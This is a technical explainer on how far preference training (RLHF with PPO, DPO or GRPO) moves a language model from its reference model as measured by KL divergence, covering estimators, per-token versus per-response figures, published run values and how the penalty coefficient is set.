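# How far preference training moves a language model from its starting point, measured in KL divergence

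## What preference training does and what its divergence counts

Preference training is a late stage in building a chat model. It adjusts a language model that can already write and answer questions, so that its answers come closer to the ones people pick when they compare several. This changes the probabilities the model gives to the possible responses to a prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures that change as a single number, in units called nats. In early published runs, it ranged from about 2 to a few dozen nats per response. Most training runs also penalize the divergence by subtracting a multiple of it from the score that training is meant to raise.

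### The stages of training

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It learns to do this in pretraining by predicting the next token across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

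OpenAI's InstructGPT models set the pattern for those later stages, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues next-token training on example answers. About 40 contractors supplied the examples, and the SFT set held about 13,000 prompts. In the second stage, the contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to give a prompt and response a single score. OpenAI fitted the model so that the difference between two responses' scores equals the log-odds that a contractor prefers the first. A difference of 1 therefore means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

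The last stage is reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Lambert describes newer, longer recipes that have many rounds of training and add another kind of reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers a program can check. Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but their objective is the same.

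### The penalized objective

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each available action. For a language model, the action is a whole response, so the policy π is the model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. Training compares the policy with a fixed reference model, π_ref, which is usually a copy of the policy from the start of reinforcement learning.

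A policy that chases the reward model's score and nothing else can end up with text that scores well and reads badly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore trained on a reduced reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score and β is the penalty coefficient. A response loses some of its score if it is more likely under the policy than under the reference model, and gains some if it is less likely. The log-ratio averaged over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, so training maximizes average reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

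β therefore sets how much reward an extra nat of divergence must add to be worthwhile. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward to have a variance of 1 over the reference model's responses and set β at 0.1 for summaries of news articles, so an extra nat had to add at least a tenth of a standard deviation of reward. For summaries of Reddit posts, they set β at 0.03. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a target. A published divergence can therefore be a setting the researchers chose rather than a finding.

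*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives two reasons for penalizing this divergence. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one stock answer, and it keeps responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also needed the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labelers rewarded continuations for being cheerful or vivid.

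The objective has an exact solution. For a given β, the best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Ideally, then, this training reweights responses that the reference model could already have produced, making the good ones more common and the bad ones less common. Real runs only approximate this solution. Lambert reports that as of 2026 the KL penalty is still the most popular form of restraint in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

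### One response, token by token

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, the log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) write this out formally in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*.

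Suppose someone asks whether a shop opens on Sundays and the policy answers "Yes, until noon." With invented probabilities, the count goes like this:

| Token | Reference probability | Policy probability | Ratio | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| until | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| noon | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| . | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
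| (end of response) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Whole response | 0.0018 | 0.00864 | 4.8 | 1.57 |

The word "until" has become less likely, which lowers the total, and "noon" adds nothing because its probability has not changed. The end of the response also counts as a token, and its probability changes if the policy has learned to stop earlier or later. The total is 1.57 nats, the natural logarithm of 4.8.

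A nat is the unit for natural logarithms. One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability and equals about 1.44 bits. The total also measures the evidence about which model wrote the answer. Someone who initially thought the two models equally likely to have written it should, after seeing it, put the odds at 4.8 to 1 in favor of the policy.

Small changes in the probability of each token can multiply into a large change for the whole response. At 10 nats, a response is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, that is 0.1 nats per token, which raises each token's probability by roughly 10 percent.

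### An average over responses and prompts

The figure for one response is not yet a divergence. The KL divergence for a prompt is the average of the log-ratio over all the responses that the policy might give, each weighted by how often the policy gives it:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

If a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives each half the time while the policy gives the first 90 percent of the time, the log-ratios are 0.59 for the first response and −1.61 for the second. Their average, weighted by the policy's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, is the KL divergence, 0.37 nats. A single response can have a negative log-ratio, but the true average is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Reversing the order of the distributions changes the result to 0.51 nats. Here, "KL divergence" means the policy-first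 order used in the training penalty, unless the text specifies the other order.

Researchers can't compute the KL divergence of a real language model exactly, because that would mean summing over an endless number of possible responses. They estimate it from responses sampled from the policy, and they use different estimators.

Researchers also average the divergence over a collection of prompts, as Amini and colleagues note, so the result depends on the choice of prompts. If a policy answers half of the prompts exactly as before and diverges by 20 nats on the rest, the mean is 10 nats, which describes neither half. The InstructGPT prompts were over 96 percent English and came mostly from OpenAI's customers. A divergence measured on prompts like those may not hold for legal questions in Polish.

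### Change in outputs, not in weights

The formula for KL divergence uses the model's output probabilities, not its weights, which are the numbers that training alters. The size of a change in the weights therefore doesn't determine the size of the divergence. Swapping two units inside a neural network, along with all their connections, changes many weights but leaves every output probability the same. A small change to influential weights can alter many answers.

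In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested what predicts forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. In their cleanest test, they trained a small image network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones and to recognize items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how its performance on the clothing declined. Three measures of weight change accounted for between 34 and 58 percent of the variation in forgetting, while KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 93 percent in the policy-first order and 96 percent in the reverse order. The fit was looser in their language-model experiments, where KL divergence in the reverse order accounted for 71 percent.

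They also examined a claim that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. In their setting, this pattern arose because bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, rounded away many small updates. When they repeated the training at higher precision, the sparsity vanished and performance was identical. The count of changed weights can therefore differ greatly between two models that perform equally well, which is a good reason to measure the models' outputs.

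### Where the measurement starts

Papers that report a KL divergence often call the starting point the "base" or "initial" model. These terms usually refer to a model that has already been through SFT, though Lambert uses "base model" for the pretrained model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* measures from what it calls the "original supervised model", and the InstructGPT penalty also measures divergence from the SFT model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures from an "initial policy", and all of its initial policies had gone through SFT. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language experiments, the "base model" is Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions.

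There are exceptions, sometimes within a single paper. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues measured divergence from a version of GPT-2 with extra training on books, but for most of their summarization runs they measured it from the pretrained GPT-2 itself. Lambert points out that the reference can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. The divergence then covers only the latest round.

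A typical figure therefore leaves out how far SFT had already moved the model from its pretrained state, and that change can account for much of what a user would notice. When labelers compared OpenAI's models, they ranked raw GPT-3 last. A well-chosen prompt improved it markedly, SFT improved it further, and PPO further still. The reported divergence covers only the PPO step. Adding an SFT figure to a preference-training figure doesn't give the total, because KL divergence is not a true distance, and the divergence from the pretrained model to the final one can be larger or smaller than the sum of the two.

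### The divergence as a budget

Because training penalizes each nat of divergence, Gao and colleagues describe divergence as "a resource to be spent", and Lambert writes that much of the research on this kind of training concerns how to spend a "KL budget". The comparison is useful as long as nobody assumes that a given amount of divergence always has the same effect. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that add divergence without affecting the reward. A very small change in the right place, however, can alter behavior substantially while adding little divergence. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare how much optimization different methods have done, because methods differ in how fast they increase it.

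A figure of 10 nats measures how distinguishable the policy's responses are from the reference model's, on average, over some set of prompts. It does not show which responses changed or whether they improved. If training has to keep the divergence within a limit, the questions are how much divergence real training runs use and what changes in behavior that amount allows.

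## Measuring the divergence and making reported figures comparable

Measuring the divergence takes the two models, a set of prompts and a few lines of code. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, gives a short version that samples responses from the policy, scores the same tokens under both models and subtracts one total from the other. A complete measurement has six steps:

1. Choose prompts that resemble the model's intended use.
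2. Sample one or more responses to each prompt from the policy, at temperature 1, the setting that leaves its probabilities unchanged.
3. Run each response through both models and record the log-probability that each model gives to every token, including the token that ends the response.
4. At each token, subtract the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, and add up the differences over the response.
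5. Average these totals over the responses to each prompt, and then over the prompts.
6. Report the spread of the totals, along with the number of prompts and the average response length.

In this procedure, the policy generates the samples and the reference model only scores them. Sampling from the reference model instead would estimate the KL divergence in the reverse direction.

KL divergence can be measured even when training doesn't penalize it. Lambert shows the KL curve of a run on OLMo 2 7B, an open model, with the penalty coefficient β set to 0. Some newer recipes, including those for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, have no penalty and no reference model. Anyone who wants a figure for such a model has to pick an earlier checkpoint and measure the divergence from it.

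More responses per prompt can't make up for too few prompts. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) derive separate limits on the errors in the penalized reward that come from sampling prompts and from sampling responses. The first limit shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, and the second with the square root of the total number of responses. Sampling ten responses to each of 100 prompts takes about as much compute as sampling one response to each of 1,000 prompts, but the limit on the prompt error is about three times as large with 100 prompts.

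### Four estimators

The average of the log-ratios in step 5 is the simplest of several estimators. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, labeled it k1 and described two less noisy alternatives, k2 and k3. If ρ is the reference model's probability for a sampled response divided by the policy's, the three are:

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

For the six-token answer about the shop's opening hours, which was 4.8 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model, k1 is 1.57, k2 is 1.23 and k3 is 0.78. The estimators can give different values for one response, so they are better judged by how their averages behave over many.

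The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition, but single values vary so widely that a small sample can give a negative average. k2 is never negative. Its average is close to the KL divergence when the two distributions nearly coincide, but becomes less accurate as they grow further apart. k3, which is also never negative, adds ρ − 1 to k1. Because ρ averages 1 over the policy's own samples, the added term doesn't change the average. It tends to be high when k1 is low, so it can cancel some of the noise.

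Amini and colleagues proposed a fourth, the Rao–Blackwellized estimator, named after a statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known. The policy still writes a response, but at each position the estimator uses all the tokens the policy could have chosen there, where k1 uses only the one it chose:

RB = Σ_t Σ_a π(a|s_t) · log [ π(a|s_t) / π_ref(a|s_t) ]

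Here s_t is the prompt plus the response up to position t, and a runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the shop answer can start only with "Yes" or "No". Training raised the probability of "Yes" from 0.30 to 0.60, so k1 is 0.69 nats if the policy picks "Yes" and −0.56 if it picks "No". The Rao–Blackwellized estimator gives their weighted average, 0.19, in both cases. The only remaining randomness is in the earlier tokens that lead to each position. Amini and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased, is never negative and has a variance no higher than that of k1. It needs the full list of token probabilities, but both models compute that list anyway, so the amount of computation is of the same order.

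| Estimator | Average | Schulman, 0.005 nats: bias; standard deviation | Schulman, 0.5 nats: bias; standard deviation | Amini and colleagues, sentiment model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct | 0%; 20 | 0%; 2 | 6.76 ± 0.16 |
| k2 | Biased | 0.2%; 1.42 | 25%; 1.73 | Not tested |
| k3 | Correct in theory | 0%; 1.42 | 0%; 1.7 | 6.28 ± 2.54 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | Correct | Not tested | Not tested | 6.76 ± 0.11 |

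Schulman compared two bell curves of equal width, first with their centers slightly apart and then further apart. The table gives the standard deviation he found for each estimator as a multiple of the true divergence. From these results, he judged k3 better than k2 in every respect.

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on language models. Their reference model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on movie reviews, and they used DPO to train it to write positive ones. They took the first two to eight tokens of 512 reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 responses to each. The last column of the table shows the estimates from one response per prompt. The ±0.16 for k1 implies that estimates from single responses to the same prompt typically fall 3 or 4 nats from their average. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator cut the variance by about half, as doubling the number of responses would. With ten responses per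 prompt, the standard deviation was 0.03 for the Rao–Blackwellized estimator and still 0.79 for k3.

### Why k3 fails on whole responses

k3 did badly in the sentiment test because Amini and colleagues applied it to whole responses. The variance of a single k3 value is the variance of k1, plus the variance of ρ, minus twice the sum of the KL divergences in both orders. k3 is therefore less noisy than k1 only while the variance of ρ stays small.

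For normal distributions like Schulman's, the variance of ρ is e^(2·KL) − 1, and k3 no longer has a lower variance than k1 above about 0.63 nats. At 10 nats, the standard deviation is 4.5 nats for k1 and about 22,000 nats for k3, while the average of k2 would be 60 nats instead of 10.

The noise comes from rare responses that were far more likely under the reference model than under the trained one. In the sentiment test, these were often negative reviews, which the trained model had almost stopped writing. A sample without any of them gives a k3 estimate about 1 nat too low. Amini and colleagues attribute the shortfall they found, 6.28 against 6.76, to numerical instability in computing ρ. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also dispute Schulman's verdict on k3 and point out that its variance can be infinite.

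Training software usually applies k3 to each token and sums the results. Divergences per token are mostly fractions of a nat, where k3 works much better, although a single token whose probability under the policy has fallen close to zero can still produce a huge value. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) trained diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right, with the estimator applied to whole responses in the loss. The reward stayed low with k3, but the model learned with k2.

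For a published figure, the safest choices are the Rao–Blackwellized estimator and k1 with plenty of responses.

### Estimators inside the training loss

An estimator that gives the right value for the KL divergence can still push training in the wrong direction. Training adjusts the weights along a gradient, the direction in which a quantity changes fastest. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that the policy affects the KL divergence through both the responses it produces and the log-ratio of each response. Standard software computes the gradient through the log-ratio only, so it misses the effect of changes in which responses the policy produces.

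If the k1 estimator is used as a loss term, its gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy close to the starting model. If k3 is used instead, training on whole responses follows the gradient of the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped. k2 gives the correct gradient, although it is a biased estimate of the divergence itself.

InstructGPT used the older approach of subtracting k1 from the reward as a plain number. Liu and colleagues prove that this has the same average gradient as k2 in the loss if the responses are fresh samples from the current policy. They describe k3 in the loss as an approximation that holds only near the reference model. When a response has become 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model, the correct penalty pushes its probability down with a strength of 10, while the k3 penalty does so with a strength of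 just under 1. When a response has become 22,000 times less likely, the correct penalty pushes its probability up with a strength of 10, and the k3 penalty with about 22,000.

This matters because group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used successor to PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, puts k3 in the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four arrangements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and also with k3 in the loss, despite the latter's biased gradient. It became unstable with k1 in the loss and collapsed with k3 in the reward. Putting k1 in the reward, the only arrangement with a correct gradient, also led to better results on the training task and on others. In a smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues, runs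 with k1 in the loss were nearly indistinguishable from runs with no penalty.

An early token changes what the policy writes next, and so changes the divergence at later tokens. Tang and Munos show that computing the penalty as a token-level loss leaves out this effect, so even a correct estimator gives only part of the gradient.

Noise in the gradient matters as well as bias. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with a k1-based gradient and 18 with a Rao–Blackwellized one, varying β between 0.01 and 0.1. The Rao–Blackwellized gradient produced 76 percent of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence.

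Two runs with the same β can therefore have had quite different penalties, so reporting β does not replace measuring the divergence. A KL curve computed with the token-level k3 estimator can be a fair measurement even if k3 was the wrong choice for the loss.

### Per token and per response

The most common reason two figures can't be compared is that one is a sum over the response and the other is a mean over tokens. The log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the response, so only the average response length is needed to convert one figure to the other.

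An early summarization run might report 14 nats per response, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Dividing by length gives about 0.3 to 0.6 nats per token. A chat model that diverges by 0.3 nats per token and writes 500-token answers diverges by 150 nats per response. Such an answer is typically about 10^65 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, although the average change per token is no larger than in the summaries.

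Multiplying a per-token figure by the average response length gives the exact mean per response only if the per-token figure pools all the tokens, as the GRPO objective in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) does. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a total log-ratio of 20 nats, and another has 900 tokens and 45 nats. The mean per response is 32.5 nats. Pooling the tokens gives 65/1,000, or 0.065 nats per token, and multiplying that by the average length of 500 tokens gives 32.5 again. If the software first averages within each response, it gets 0.2 and 0.05, whose mean is 0.125. Multiplying that by 500 gives 62.5 nats, nearly twice the correct figure.

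The code usually shows which of these a figure is. Without the code, a value well below 1 nat for responses of several hundred tokens is probably a mean over tokens.

Length can also change during training. If a policy stays at 0.1 nats per token while its answers grow from 250 to 500 tokens, its KL per response rises from 25 to 50 nats. Plotting response length beside the KL curve shows whether this has happened. A cap on length lowers the measured KL per response, because the measurement leaves out whatever the policy would have written after the cutoff.

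### Other reasons why figures differ

Sampling temperature matters because the log-ratios average to a KL divergence only if the responses come from the same distribution that the software scores. A temperature below 1 shifts the sampling distribution toward the model's most likely tokens. According to the documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, k3 still gives a non-negative number when tokens come from any distribution other than the one being scored, but it no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction.

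In the earlier example of a prompt with two possible responses, the reference model gives each half the time and the policy gives the first 90 percent of the time, so the divergence is 0.37 nats. If researchers always take the policy's likeliest response but score it with its original 90 percent probability, they get 0.59. A policy that always gives that response has a divergence of 0.69. A simple test for this mismatch between sampling and scoring is to average ρ over many sampled tokens. The average should be close to 1, but here it would be 0.56.

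Scoring responses with the reference model's probabilities at a lower temperature sharpens its distribution, which changes the starting point. If the reference model gives two responses 60 and 40 percent of the time and the policy gives them 90 and 10 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.23 nats. At temperature 0.5, the reference model's probabilities become 69 and 31 percent, and the divergence falls to 0.12 although the policy hasn't changed. If the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, every log-ratio should be zero at the start of training, apart from small numerical differences. A KL curve that starts clearly above zero suggests that the software has altered one of the two distributions. If the software sharpens both in the same way, the curve still starts at zero, and the sharpening can be detected only by reading the scoring code.

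Some software clips log-ratios to keep extreme responses from destabilizing training. With a limit of 10 nats, two responses with log-ratios of 30 and 2 average 6 instead of 16. Tang and colleagues show that sampling more responses doesn't remove this error. Raising the limit reduces it but makes the average noisier. In a histogram of the log-ratios, clipped values pile up exactly at the limit. Recomputing the average without clipping corrects the error.

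Replacing the reference model during training resets the measured KL divergence. Liu and colleagues mention ProRL, a method for long training runs that does this periodically, which makes the KL curve drop suddenly toward zero at each replacement. The divergences from successive stages don't add up to the total, so the only way to measure the total is to score the final policy's responses under the original model.

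Finally, the prompts may differ. Even within the sentiment experiment, Amini and colleagues found that the noise in the estimates varied greatly between positive, neutral and negative prompts. If both policies are available, measuring them on the same prompts removes the problem. If they aren't, a breakdown by type of prompt at least shows how much the choice of prompts could matter.

### A checklist for a reported figure

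The first three questions matter most, because without answers to them a figure can't be compared with any other.

1. What is the reference model: the pretrained model, the SFT model or a later checkpoint? Did it change during training?
2. Is the figure a sum over each response or a mean over tokens? If it is a mean, does it pool all the tokens?
3. How long are the policy's responses on average, and does a limit cut them off?
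4. Is the figure in nats or bits, and is it in the policy-first order? Bits convert to nats, but no formula converts one order into the other.
5. Which prompts did the researchers use, how many were there, and how much does the divergence vary between them?
6. At what temperature did the policy write its responses, and did the scoring use the same temperature? Did the researchers sharpen the reference model?
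7. Which estimator did they use, on tokens or on whole responses, and did they clip the log-ratios? Whole-response figures from k2 or k3 are unreliable beyond about 1 nat.
8. Did the researchers adjust β to hold the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues sometimes did? A KL curve that levels off at a round number is a hint that they did.
9. Does the stated spread describe responses, prompts or repeated training runs? A small error from thousands of responses gives no indication of where a second run with a different random seed would end.

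## Divergences reported by published preference-training runs

Early preference-training runs at OpenAI ended with a KL divergence of between about 2 and 19 nats per response from their reference models. Anthropic, whose models wrote longer texts, reported only that the divergence was typically below 100 nats.

Three papers supply most of the numbers. Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence for each writing style they trained a model to produce. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* lists the penalty coefficient β and the resulting divergence for six PPO runs. Anthropic's ceiling comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained dialogue models of seven sizes.

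The table also includes the DPO sentiment model on which Amini and colleagues tested their estimators, and two sets of runs on Pythia, a family of open models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) compares ways of restraining a policy as it learns to summarize. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compares a new training algorithm with PPO. Both papers plot their divergences as curves.

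| Source | Year | Task | Model size | Reference model | Response length (tokens) | β | KL per response (nats) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Descriptive continuation | 774M | GPT-2 fine-tuned on books | 24 | Adjusted | 6 | Stated target |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Cheerful continuation | 774M | GPT-2 fine-tuned on books | 24 | Adjusted | 10 | Stated target |
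| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Positive continuation, scored by a classifier | 124M | GPT-2 fine-tuned on books | 24 | Adjusted | 8 | Stated target |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Reddit summary, first reward model | 1.3B | SFT model | Up to 48 | 0.35 | 1.8 | Stated |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Reddit summary, third reward model | 1.3B | SFT model | Up to 48 | 0.10 | 3.8 | Stated |
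| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Reddit summary, third reward model | 1.3B | SFT model | Up to 48 | 0.07 | 9.4 | Stated |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Reddit summary, third reward model | 1.3B | SFT model | Up to 48 | 0.05 | 19.0 | Stated |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Reddit summary, final reward model | 1.3B | SFT model | Up to 48 | 0.05 | 18.0 | Stated |
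| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Reddit summary, final reward model | 6.7B | SFT model | Up to 48 | 0.05 | 14.0 | Stated |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Dialogue | 13M to 52B | Context-distilled model | Up to 128 | 0.001 | Typically below 100 | Stated ceiling |
| Amini and colleagues | 2025 | Positive movie review, GPT-2 with DPO | — | SFT model | — | — | 6.76 | Stated estimate |
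| Çağatan and Akgün | 2025 | Reddit summary | 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B | SFT model | — | — | Curves | Plotted |
| Brown and colleagues | 2025 | Reddit summary and dialogue | 1B | SFT model | — | Varied | Curves | Plotted |

All the numbers are whole-response figures, so none needed converting. A dash marks an empty cell.

### The runs behind the numbers

For the style tasks, GPT-2 read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more, so the targets of 6 and 10 nats equal 0.25 and 0.42 nats per generated token. Ziegler and colleagues set the temperature of both the reference model and the starting policy to 0.7, so the KL divergence from the original model would differ.

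They also gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a period between its 16th and 24th tokens, because they cut the text at that period before showing it to labelers. Part of the divergence therefore came from learning to put a period there. If the reference model did so in, say, 60 percent of its continuations, a policy that always did so and changed nothing else would have diverged by 0.51 nats. On that assumption, most of the 6 or 10 nats could have come from learning the style.

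OpenAI's next project set β in advance and reported the resulting divergence. The models summarized Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports 18.0 nats for the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy and 14.0 for the 6.7-billion one. It lists best-of-n policies in the same units and calculates their divergences with a formula for whole responses, so the PPO figures must also be sums over the response.

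At 18 nats, a summary is typically about 66 million times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model. The trained models tended to write close to the length limit. For a 48-token summary, the two final policies diverged by about 0.38 and 0.29 nats per token, and these figures would be somewhat higher if the average summary were shorter. Raising a token's log probability by 0.38 nats makes it about 45 percent more likely.

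The targets for the two human-judged style tasks and the final summarization figures fall in a narrow range, about 0.25 to 0.42 nats per token. This probably reflects the researchers' choices more than the nature of language models. Ziegler and colleagues picked their targets, and OpenAI picked the β for its final summarizers after trying others. The same summarization project also produced policies at 0.04 and 0.08 nats per token.

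The figures from Bai and colleagues need more care because their reference model was made by context distillation, not supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers gave a 52-billion-parameter pretrained model a long prompt showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by other text. They recorded the model's token probabilities on that text and trained models of every size to reproduce them without the prompt. They describe this as much closer to prompting than to the supervised stage in InstructGPT. Their reinforcement learning therefore had to teach some things that SFT would have taught in other runs, and the reported divergence includes the resulting changes.

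Each prompt was a conversation, and the policy wrote one reply of at most 128 tokens. For a reply of that length, a ceiling of 100 nats is 0.78 nats per token. A separate set of robustness experiments limited replies to 32 tokens, where 100 nats would be about 3.1 nats per token. The ceiling appears in a remark on why the penalty had little effect, and it covers many runs, so it doesn't show whether the 52-billion-parameter model ended at 20 nats or at 90.

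Bai and colleagues estimated the divergence from samples during training, on a mixture of 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and 369,000 that a language model had written. Brown and colleagues measured it after training, on held-out prompts. A policy may have moved further on prompts it was trained on than on new ones, so a figure from training isn't necessarily a good estimate of the divergence in later use.

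### How β affects the divergence

A lower β allows more divergence, and a simple argument predicts how much more. Bai and colleagues point out that for small departures from the starting model, reward should rise in proportion to the departure, while KL divergence rises with its square. If s is the size of the departure, a·s the reward it adds and b·s² the divergence, training maximizes

a·s − β·b·s²

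The best value of s is a/(2βb). At that point, the divergence is a²/(4bβ²), so halving β quadruples it.

Three of OpenAI's summarization runs can be used to check the rule, because they used the same SFT model and the same reward model with different values of β. The divergence was 3.8 nats at a β of 0.10, from which the rule predicts 7.8 nats at 0.07 and 15.2 at 0.05. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports 9.4 and 19.0, about 20% and 25% higher. The rule is close enough to help in planning a run. For example, someone who measures 5 nats at a β of 0.10 and wants 10 could start by trying 0.07.

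Three single runs are weak evidence for a general law, though, and the argument assumes that training finds the best policy for its β. On the task judged by a classifier, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the highest reward any policy could earn at each divergence. After 2 million continuations, PPO's reward was still well below that estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap. OpenAI trained its summarizers on 1 million summaries, so they may also have fallen short of the best policy.

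The rule fails when the reward model changes. Extended to a β of 0.35, it predicts about 0.3 nats, but OpenAI's run at that setting ended at 1.8 nats. That run used the first reward model, trained on about 10,800 comparisons, and started from an earlier SFT model. The constants a and b depend on both models, so a β–KL curve from one project can't predict the divergence in another.

The divergence also depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling both β and every score leaves the training objective's best policy unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues used rewards with a variance of 1 and the later OpenAI project used log-odds, so Ziegler's β of 0.03 for Reddit posts can't be directly compared with the later project's 0.05. If two reward models rank responses identically but one spreads its scores twice as widely, the rule predicts four times as much divergence for the wider scores at the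 same β.

Within one OpenAI project, three runs with the same β of 0.05 ended at KL divergences of 19.0, 18.0 and 14.0 nats. The largest model diverged least, but its run also used a different reward model, about half the learning rate and half the batch size, so size may not be the reason. Çağatan and Akgün likewise found that a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained well with little divergence, but they ran each setting only once.

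Brown and colleagues varied β for PPO and for their own algorithm, KLQ, and plotted the final reward against the final divergence. The reward did not rise steadily with the divergence, even after smoothing, and they attributed most of the differences between the two algorithms to noise. Comparisons of methods or model sizes can therefore be misleading if they rely on a single run at one β.

### Adjusting β to reach a target

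To hold some of their runs near a target divergence, Ziegler and colleagues used a controller. After each measurement, it computes a relative error e and then a new β:

e = (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the target is 10 nats. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the divergence is zero. The error is −1, which the limit cuts to −0.2, so β falls by 2 percent. If the divergence stays well below the target, β halves after about 35 adjustments, and the weaker penalty lets the policy move further. If the divergence then rises to 11 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1 percent. At 12 nats or more, β rises by 2 percent each time.

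The limit keeps one noisy measurement from changing β much, but the controller can still make large changes over a whole run. A run of 2 million continuations in batches of 1,024 has about 1,950 batches. With one adjustment per batch, β could fall to a tenth of its initial value within about 115 batches.

With such a controller, the final β is a result of training. If training has found the best policy for its divergence, then the higher the final β, the more reward the policy could still gain by moving further. Papers that report a target would tell readers more if they also reported the final β.

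The controller targets the total KL divergence of each response, which caused no problems when every continuation had 24 tokens. If a chat model's responses grow from 100 to 200 tokens under a 10-nat target, the policy has to halve its average divergence per token to stay on target, whether or not that improves its answers.

### The penalty paid

Multiplying β by the KL divergence gives the average penalty subtracted from a policy's reward. These penalties can be compared only between runs whose rewards are on the same scale. OpenAI's summarization runs and Anthropic's dialogue runs both expressed reward in log-odds, so their penalties are comparable, although the labelers judged different kinds of text.

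For OpenAI's run at 19.0 nats, the average penalty was 0.05 × 19.0, or 0.95. A difference of 0.95 in log-odds between two summaries corresponds to a predicted 72 percent chance that a labeler picks the better one. In the final runs, the penalty was 0.90 for the smaller model and 0.70 for the larger. Bai and colleagues used a much smaller β of 0.001, so the penalty for even 100 nats was only 0.1, which corresponds to a 52.5 percent chance that a person picks the better of two replies. Anthropic's models would have had to diverge by 950 nats to receive the same penalty as OpenAI's 19-nat policy.

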